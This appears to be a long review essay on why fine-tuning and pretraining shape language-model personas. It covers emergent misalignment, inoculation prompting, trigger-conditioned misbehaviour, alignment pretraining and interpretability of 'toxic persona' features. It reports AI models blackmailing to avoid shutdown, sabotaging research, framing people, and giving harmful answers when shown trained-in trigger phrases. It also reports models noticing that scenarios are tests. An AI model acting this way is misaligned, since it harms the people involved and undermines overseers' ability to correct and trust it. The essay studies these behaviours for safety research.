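Marks and colleagues call the strict version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning". Training a model to continue an input $x$ with $y$ raises the weight of the hypotheses about the source of $x$ that predicted $y$, and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. For the Assistant's character $c$ and training pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, this gives

$$p(c\mid \text{training})\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

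To predict what a training example will teach, one should ask what sort of character would give the reply it contains. For example, Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. People who used those bird names tended to live at that time.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code containing security holes that nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Assistant in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious Assistant puts security holes in half of its programs and an honest one in 1% of them. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that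 the Assistant is malicious by 50, so three flawed programs raise the probability from 0.0001 to about 0.93.

Real models are less consistent than this, even after thousands of examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Afterwards, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

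The partial spread makes more sense with a third hypothesis, an Assistant who gives bad advice on one subject and is otherwise normal. This character predicts the training data as well as a thoroughly malicious one, so more examples don't change their relative probability. If the prior favours the narrow character by three to one, the malicious one supplies about a quarter of the answers on other subjects. How far bad behaviour spreads would then depend mostly on which kind of character the pretraining text made more likely. Researchers cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) argue that the broad solution is also more stable than the narrow one and has a lower loss. If so, the training data slightly favour the broad solution.

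Marks and colleagues give another reason, besides the coin-flip experiment, for doubting the strict version. Researchers have found internal features that exist only after post-training, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. These features are a small minority, under 1 percent in one study, but pure conditioning would not create any, because it would only reweight what the model already represented.

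The order of training also matters, which contradicts the strict version, since a product of likelihoods is the same in any order. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained models on harmful advice and on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. Models trained on the consciousness claims last gave fewer harmful answers than models trained on the harmful advice alone, but training on the claims first hardly changed the rate. Fine-tuning is therefore at best a form of conditioning that gives recent evidence extra weight.

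### The same code for a good reason

Even a loose version of the idea makes the distinctive prediction that an identical reply should teach a model something different if the request gives an innocent reason for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same programming requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the original tests.

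In the invented example, a malicious Assistant and an honest one would both give a flawed program to a teacher who asked for one. Supplying the program therefore multiplies the odds of malice by about 1, and the probability of malice stays at 0.0001. An explanation based only on the text of the replies would predict the same damage whether or not the user had asked for a flawed program.

Inoculation prompting is a safety technique based on this prediction. Developers add an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour is expected, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully.

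In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a system message describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The model then behaved well with no system message, or with one describing it as helpful, honest and harmless. But "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Messages stating that the model writes insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

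Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in the security-course control. They put test questions inside a request for class materials, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. With this framing, GPT-4.1 trained on the course data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent, so the effect depends on the model.

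Conditional misalignment, in which a model gives misaligned answers mainly when prompts resemble its bad training data, also appears when developers dilute bad data with good. After training on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on standard questions. The rate was 22.3 percent when it received a system message with instructions to fill in a code template and format its answer as a Python string. Another experiment used recipes as training data, with poison only in the fish recipes. One model trained this way gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

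The two-level formula fits these results if training changes $p(c\mid g)$, the character expected in each type of document, rather than one overall belief about the Assistant. The model then expects a saboteur in a code template but not in an ordinary chat. This is close to what the genre-inference hypothesis requires, except that the document types here are defined by format and subject, not by plot.

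It is less clear that the models infer anything from what the cues mean. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The system message during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the test used the same message and answer format, the model nearly always gave its name as Hitler. It also did so at substantial rates when the message was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though that instruction calls for the opposite behavior. The shared words seem to have acted as a trigger. However, results varied widely between training runs, and when training used a different inoculation message, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

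Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a message that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers, it later gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time under that message, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written them. In two other models, conditional misalignment rose with how improbable the model found the training answers. These results fit the Bayesian explanation fairly well, because evidence that was already expected should change beliefs very little. But gradient descent also makes larger changes in response to improbable answers, whatever they imply about character, so the results don't single out the Bayesian explanation.

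### One bad character, or several?

If training selects a malicious character, the same character should show up in different tasks. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

Models trained on reckless financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned one every time. Yet over ten attempts at each question, these last three models also gave at least one harmful answer to 65 to 97 percent of the questions. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own very harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, it picked the harmful one as its own only 14 percent of the time, compared with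 99 percent for the model trained on financial advice. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful conduct without strengthening those that affect how a model describes itself. The single-character account could also explain safe self-descriptions as deceit, since a programmer who slips security holes into code without mentioning them is deceitful, and a deceitful character would claim to be safe. The data offer some support for this because, according to Vetter and colleagues, the makers of the legal and security datasets had removed overtly harmful answers and kept the subtle ones. But a character who lies about itself can explain any self-description, so this explanation needs an independent test, such as whether these models also lie about unrelated matters more than the others do.

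*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares training datasets. The medical, sports and financial advice datasets are close to one another and far from the insecure code dataset, which suggests that the effects depend on the dataset. According to Costa and Vicente's summary in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it also found that the distance between a question and the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts how harmful the answer will be afterwards. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produces a different relationship between distance and harm. Bad behaviour may therefore spread partly by similarity to the training examples, without a general switch to an evil character.

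Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They had four models play 100 personas and rate 30 items about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19 percent of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code.

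The answers also became less repeatable. A measure of their stability fell by 75 percent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also by 60 percent after secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general. The two kinds of code differed more clearly in how often they led to extreme ratings on a personality questionnaire. Extreme ratings made up 30 percent of GPT-4o's answers originally, 27 percent after secure code and 60 percent after insecure code. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format.

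Conditioning does not easily explain this. A model that assigns a high probability to its Assistant being malicious should still play a tour guide as well as before, because the prompt specifies the guide and the training examples were not about guides. Selecting a more malicious Assistant also doesn't explain the moral ratings. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the insecure-code models, with no role to play, gave high ratings to nearly everything.

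Costa and Vicente also recorded Qwen3-235B's internal states for 1,000 personas and measured how many independent directions the states effectively varied along. In the final layer, this number was 10.5 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. They don't claim that collapse replaces the selection of a darker character, since both could happen at once. But their results mean that broad misbehaviour after training doesn't by itself prove that the model has adopted a coherent villainous character.

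### Villains on the web

A model can only select a malicious character if it has learned about such characters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to emergent misalignment. Many described fictional villains, domination or people who justified harming others. Some features responded to sarcasm and mockery on almost any subject, so tone seems to matter as well as content.

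They then tested whether training on the retrieved documents would make models misaligned. For three models, they selected 1,000 documents, generated a user question for each document to answer, and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. Training on these question-and-answer pairs did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, in a run where 32 percent of the answers were incoherent.

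In the version that worked, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 27B trained on 1,000 of these pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, and just under 10 percent of its answers were incoherent. Pairs based on documents selected for one Gemma model also worked on the other. With pairs inspired by random web pages, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 4.0 percent, so the villainous content was a large part of the cause but not all of it.

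Vetter and colleagues put the human-written text in the assistant's own turn, so the position of the text can't explain this failure. Position did matter in Liu and colleagues' prompts, where harmful advice had a large effect as example answers and almost none as documents to consult. Perhaps answering a question with a fan page about a villain suggests that the assistant recites web pages, while answering with cruel advice suggests that it is cruel. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format of the answers or the phrasing of a language model made the difference. Question-and-answer pairs with answers written by people could help to separate the two.

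### What models read about AI

Training on documents that describe AIs can change how the Assistant behaves. In a study cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Stories about AI could have the same effect if a model treats them as information about what AIs do.

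Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying what the training data said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions. The AIs in these documents chose the misaligned action in one model's data and the aligned action in the other's.

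Afterwards, the researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions, and the researchers used the rest to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

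| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations (%) | Misaligned choices, other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to ordinary models because it involves text that people wrote. Human-written text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action more often. Synthetic documents with bad examples raised the log odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.24 in the covered situations, while those with good examples lowered them by about 2.1. One possible reason for the difference is that the web already contains many examples of misaligned AIs, so more of them add little. The good documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative,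 which ordinary text may seldom do.

These results warrant caution. With two options, 45 percent is close to what guessing would produce, so the ordinary model may have had no strong expectation of misconduct. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than running an email account, and the researchers trained only one model per condition.

The effect of the documents about aligned AIs persisted after post-training. With a system message asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which simple conditioning would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour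 easier for post-training to target. In models tested before post-training, synthetic documents added near the end of training had a larger effect than about ten times as many spread throughout it.

The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. The experiment therefore shows that training on documents about AIs shapes what a model expects an AI to do, but not that fiction has a special role. To test whether it does, researchers could train one model on documents that present some misconduct only as news, and another on documents that present the same misconduct only as fiction. If a belief about genre is involved, the model trained on the fiction should misbehave mainly when a scenario resembles a story.

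### Stories, constitutions and advice

Kutasov and colleagues thought the blackmail came from expectations based on dramatic fiction, and they tried to change those expectations. They generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chats, and compared it with one trained only on the chats. Training on the stories significantly reduced misconduct.

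Larger collections had larger effects. A mixture of fictional stories and other documents about the constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories emphasised good mental health, such as staying calm and setting boundaries, and many described difficult conversations with users.

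The stories' success fits the genre-inference hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model learned that AIs are decent in any kind of text. The factual documents helped too, and many of the stories had no thriller plot. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories were necessary, and that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

The two-level formula shows how little the blackmail rate reveals about the cause. In the invented office example, the forecast of blackmail after two cues was 0.36. Training could reduce it to 0.073 in any of three ways:

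| What training changes | Before | After | Forecast of blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the text is a thriller | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.073 |
| Share of thrillers with a scheming AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| Chance that a cornered schemer resorts to blackmail | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.073 |

Researchers could tell these apart by asking the trained model to write a thriller about an AI with another name. If the fictional AI still schemes as often but the model itself no longer blackmails anyone, the training has probably either changed how the model classifies its own situation or separated its Assistant from fictional AIs. If fictional AIs have also become honest, the training has changed what the model expects of the genre.

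Other experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios or conversations instead of stories. In the scenarios, which closely resembled the tests, the AI could pursue its goal by unethical means but refrained. In the conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

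| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good conduct | 30 | 15 |
| Near-copies, with better ethical reasoning | 30 | about 3 |
| Near-copies, with better ethical reasoning | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, although the AI in the advice conversations faced no threat and had no tools. Claude had rewritten each reply in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training.

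Better ethical reasoning is the most direct explanation, and the one Kutasov and colleagues favour. In their excerpts, before the advice training, the model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal and concludes that it should use the affair as leverage. After the training, it considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and accepts the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision. Neither excerpt treats the events as a story, though a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

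Conditioning on character explains much of the same evidence. Bland, acceptable advice is weak evidence of good character because almost any character could give it. A careful argument against a wrong that would be easy to commit is much stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues report a related effect, in which training on very well-behaved replies reduced later misconduct more when a system message before them told the model to stop at nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good character behaves well 99 percent of the time without pressure and a bad one 50 percent. Good conduct then roughly doubles the odds that the character is good. If the system message lowers these rates to 90 and 5 percent, good conduct multiplies the odds by 18.

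There is separate evidence for gaps in safety training. The researchers took a set of harmful chat requests used in safety training and added descriptions of tools and more varied system messages. The tools were never useful for the requests, and a human user was always present. Even so, models trained on a mix that included these examples improved faster on the misconduct tests. Drama can't explain this, because the requests stayed the same, but document type might. A model that learned to behave well only in plain chats could treat a list of tools as a sign of a different kind of text, where that training doesn't apply.

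On that reading, the gap in training and the inference about document type are parts of the same explanation, and neither requires the model to be plotting. This would also explain why training on near-copies of a test teaches a model less than its test results suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

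After training on the documents, models still answered differently when asked about Claude's views than when asked about their own. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the Claude persona. The result resembles their earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had another name. Still, the improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on practice tasks.

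### When good behaviour spreads

If a model can infer a bad character from bad examples in one area, it should also be able to infer a good character from good examples. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the small model Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90 percent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 safe replies to requests about either harassment or illegal activity.

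The improvement spread well beyond the training topic. Even the worst of these narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. To check whether the effect reached new subjects, the researchers removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any example of illegal activity that also involved misinformation. The models still improved on the missing subjects.

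A model could achieve all this by learning to refuse anything that looks harmful, without acquiring a character. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of the safe replies, each based on a different constitution. One judged actions by their consequences, one by moral duties, and one by virtues such as honesty. The fourth made the AI subordinate to humans. The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse various ethical statements. A general habit of refusal would not help the models answer these questions.

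The models trained on consequentialist replies leaned towards consequentialist statements, and those trained on replies about duty leaned towards statements about duty, even when all the safety examples concerned harassment or crime. The evidence from the other two constitutions was weaker, because the original model already agreed with statements about virtue and the subordinate models matched their expected profile less well.

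The conditioning account predicts these results, because a refusal that mentions a victim's suffering is evidence about the speaker's ethics as well as its caution. But such a refusal also contains the vocabulary of consequences, and a model that had learned only the vocabulary might endorse statements that use it. A stricter test would be to have the models choose between actions in new dilemmas described without the language of any ethical theory.

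## What has been found inside the models

Experiments on prompts and training data vary a model's inputs and measure its outputs. The genre-inference hypothesis and its main rival, in which cues affect the persona directly, can both predict the same rate of blackmail. They differ about the steps between input and output, so telling them apart requires changing the model's internal variables at those steps.

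### A test that would separate the two routes

The two accounts correspond to two causal graphs:

$$\text{cues}\to\text{genre}\to\text{persona}\to\text{words}$$

$$\text{cues}\to\text{persona}\to\text{words}$$

Suppose researchers had found an internal direction that tracks whether a text is a thriller. They could write two versions of an inbox, one dramatic and one plain, that describe the AI in exactly the same words. They would first run the plain version with the direction set to its value from the dramatic version. If the AI then behaves worse, genre must be responsible, because the persona cues have not changed. Next, they would run the dramatic version with the direction held at its value from the plain version. If the drama acts through genre, the bad behaviour should disappear.

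The table shows what each account predicts, using the forecasts from the invented office example.

| Run | Blackmail if cues act only through genre | Blackmail if cues act only on the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Plain text, genre set to "dramatic" | 0.36 | 0.009 |
| Dramatic text | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Dramatic text, genre held at "plain" | 0.009 | 0.36 |

If both routes operate, the figure in the last row should fall somewhere in between.

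It is hard to find a direction that represents only genre. Thrillers contain more villains than office records do, so a direction that separates the two will probably also partly represent villainy, and adding it could produce a villain directly rather than through genre. Researchers could extract the direction from passages without AIs or villains, such as descriptions of places. They would also need to test random directions of the same size, because any strong disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

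There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, but researchers have carried out several of its parts.

### Reading the type of text

Something like document type can be read from a model's activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a passage's type from Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over the passage. They scored the probes by F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier and here gives every type equal weight. The best score was 0.98 on machine-written passages of instruction, explanation, speech, narrative and code. It was 0.71 on real web texts in eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

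A probe can succeed by picking up vocabulary that any network would pass along. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights, and these did worse, so training had evidently made the type of text easier for a probe to detect. The score of 0.98 isn't very surprising, because code and narrative look so different. The web result is more informative because its categories overlap. Neither dataset separates genres in the sense that matters for persona shifts, since a thriller and a romantic comedy would both count as narrative.

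A probe can also decode a variable that does not affect the model's behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a language model gambles differently when its earlier gains and losses exist only on paper than when they are final. A linear probe could decode which case applied, but steering along the decoded direction did not change the model's risk choices. Showing that genre affects a model's behavior would likewise require intervening on the representation that a probe decodes.

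### Switching off story components

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used interventions to study narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative. Their score averages three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (the prominence of characters who act and respond to events), the sequencing of events, and the building of a world that a reader can imagine. They studied the base models GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

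The researchers looked for attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features in each model that became more active as texts became more narrative. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature means something a person can recognise. The researchers ran 13,530 short texts from 18 genres through the models and kept every head, neuron and feature whose average activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or more. In Llama, they kept 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features (about 0.1 percent of all its features).

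They then ablated (switched off) these parts and measured how much worse the models predicted 394 other texts that people had rated. Ablating the features hurt prediction more on more narrative texts, with a correlation between narrativity and extra loss of 0.83 to 0.86 in the three models. Ablating equally many random features gave correlations close to zero. Ablating the neurons gave correlations from 0.65 to 0.84. The heads mattered much less.

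Ablation also changed what the models wrote. The researchers asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on the same 90 topics. Without the narrative features, Llama's ratings fell by 1.5 points for agency, 1.2 for events and 1.0 for world building, while random ablation lowered each by about 0.1 or less. In one example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama described a cyclist who swerves away from a car and falls off. It wrote repair advice instead after the researchers ablated only the features most closely tied to agency.

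The effects were smaller on story tasks. In a test where a model chooses the sensible ending for a four-sentence story, ablating the features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. On questions about personal blog stories, the differences were 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama. Accuracy on elementary science questions showed no comparable drop, so the features seem to matter specifically for narrative.

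These results show that components tied to the very broad distinction between stories and non-stories help determine what a model writes. The researchers selected components by how narrative a text was. A thriller and a romantic comedy can be equally narrative, so this method would tend to find what the two genres share and miss what separates them. It also picked up surface features, since the automatic descriptions of some components mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences.

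The researchers measured whether a text had active characters, but not what those characters were like, such as whether they were honest. The same method could compare thrillers with equally narrative comedies. One could then ablate the thriller features and count the threats the model makes.

In both Gemma and Llama, ablating the agency features lowered the ratings for event sequencing more than ablating the event features did. Stories in these models appear to depend heavily on characters, so a model may not store genre and persona as separately as the causal graph implies.

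### Features for bad characters

The evidence that persona affects a model's words is much stronger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for the cause of broad misbehaviour in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen during fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Steering against these ten also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

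Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The feature also responds to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment.

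Some of the other nine features look more like document types than characters. Five of the ten labels refer to fiction or narration: sarcasm in fiction, conflict in fan fiction, a mixture of fiction, understatement in fictional narratives, and first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten track properties shared across long stretches of a document. Steering GPT-4o with the feature for conflict in fan fiction makes its answers to the same questions more misaligned, which resembles the first half of the decisive test.

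It is still weak evidence for the genre explanation. The researchers chose these features because they caused misalignment, so we can't tell how many fiction features have no such effect. Fan fiction about conflict is also full of hostile characters, and the feature may represent those characters as well as the genre. The researchers also did not check whether steering with a fiction feature activated the toxic persona feature, or whether blocking one would stop the other.

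The features had distinct effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations to break the law but not to more factual errors, while steering with the satire feature did increase factual errors. The feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on cartoonishly bad advice than in models trained on subtly bad advice, and the first group also gave more absurd answers. A reader would probably also take such obviously bad advice as a joke. However, the comparison used only one training run per dataset.

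Marks and colleagues cited the toxic persona feature to support their persona selection model, along with two related findings. Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making things up. Adding a vector produces the trait. Training data, system messages and examples of the trait in a prompt all shift the model along the same vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, the vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. This fits the rival account well, since an example of cruelty can increase cruelty without the model inferring what sort of document it is reading.

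Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis" that measures how close a model is to its default persona, the Assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. The axis already exists in base models. Steering a chat model far enough away from the Assistant makes it stop identifying as an AI. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, push a model away from the Assistant without steering.

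*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples of steering the other way, towards the Assistant. A prompt cast Llama 3.3 70B as a bitter person who takes out frustration through cyberbullying. Without steering, the model wrote a first-person plan to attack people from fake accounts. With steering, it made detached remarks about why successful people can seem annoying. The prompt was the same both times, so the change in persona caused the change in words. To test the earlier step, whether genre changes the persona, researchers could measure a model's position on this axis while it reads the same events written as a thriller and as office correspondence.

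Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased. Features a model learned from ordinary text may be easier for people to interpret than features that appeared only in post-training. Interpretability researchers would then find familiar characters more often than their importance justifies.

### Removing a persona and putting it in

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a reply and then processed it twice, once after a system message that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a message that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The reply's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of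 difference in each, which together define a subspace. The subspaces from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008.

All of this came from the model as released, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain while deleting the persona subspace from its activations throughout training. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 percent when a random subspace was deleted instead. Injecting the persona subspace into the original model raised the rate from zero to 45.4 percent as the strength increased, while injecting a random direction of equal size had no effect.

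The subspace partly overlaps the Assistant axis, so deleting it might have worked by changing the Assistant in general. Nadaf removed the shared part and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still zero.

The main weakness is that the model with the deleted subspace also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Deleting the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a reckless adviser at all, which would make it less surprising that recklessness didn't spread. When Nadaf instead deleted the subspace only after training, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by just 36 percent.

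Nadaf also compared two explanations for why training on bad advice affects other behaviour. On the inference account, the model treats the advice as evidence about its author. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. Bad advice about medicine alone could come from an adviser who is bad on only that subject, but bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code could not. So the inference account predicts that a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers all four subjects than when it covers one.

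The results were mixed. On the measure Nadaf had chosen in advance, training on four subjects together raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding up the weight changes from four separate trainings did. On another measure, which subtracts the log probability of aligned answers, training on the four together scored 9.2 lower. The model trained on all four subjects wrote misaligned answers 27 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15 percent for single subjects, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

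The control that gave an innocent reason for the insecure code also had mixed results. The first training step moved the model slightly but fairly consistently further towards misaligned answers when the code came without a reason than when the same code was for a security course. After full training, however, the models trained on code without a reason gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, which is the opposite of what the inference account predicts.

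### Is the character just a style?

Genre includes style, so Nadaf tested whether a persona direction is mainly a direction for prose style. Nadaf built subspaces for style and topic in the same way as the persona subspace, which overlapped the style subspace by 0.18 and the topic subspace by 0.10. Most of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, though the overlap between them is more than a hundred times what chance would produce. The small overlap doesn't rule out that style influences the persona, because a cause and its effect can lie along different directions.

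Changes in character can also cause changes in style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to push three chat models towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or condoning physical force. A language model then rated the text on 15 properties of style and argument, including formality, metaphor and the use of evidence. In 86 percent of the comparisons, steering the behaviour also changed the style. The steered text tended to be more ambiguous, contradictory and metaphorical. Seeing style and character change together therefore doesn't show which changed first.

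Adarsh and colleagues then added a second direction to undo one stylistic change at a time. They tested six properties, using cases where steering had moved the rating from one extreme to the other. The correction worked in 78 percent of cases. In about 93 percent of those successes, the model still preferred the same answer as before the correction, which suggests that style and behaviour are partly separable. The main exception was restoring formality in Qwen3-8B, which preserved the preference only 61 percent of the time.

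Adarsh and colleagues steered the behaviour directly and then corrected the style. This resembles blocking the genre variable, but behaviour comes after genre in the causal graph, so correcting the style would not be expected to undo the steering even if genre normally controlled the persona. An informative test would start with dramatic text and hold the style or genre representation at its plain value.

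### Making fake content seem less fake

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes the experiments that come closest to changing a model's belief about document type. The researchers first compared the finished model with an earlier post-training snapshot on tests of misconduct. Several features were much more active in the finished model, including features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. These three were active from the start of a blackmail scenario told through emails.

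Across the blackmail tests, the ten features whose activity increased most during post-training included one for fictional content and one for business email. The model apparently detected signs of both a story and an office record, though some of this activity may come from the model's own replies, which the measurement included. Features for harmful AI personas became less active over the same period, but it is unclear whether either change caused the other.

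The researchers then inhibited, or steered against, 14 directions. These included the features above, others for fantasy and simulation, and the difference between "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios that gave it a chance to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. The unmodified model never did, and in over 80 percent of cases it said that the scenario looked like a test. Inhibiting any of the directions made it say this less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misconduct, usually in fewer than 5 percent of scenarios and at most in 8 or 9 percent. Inhibiting ten random features with equal force led to no misconduct.

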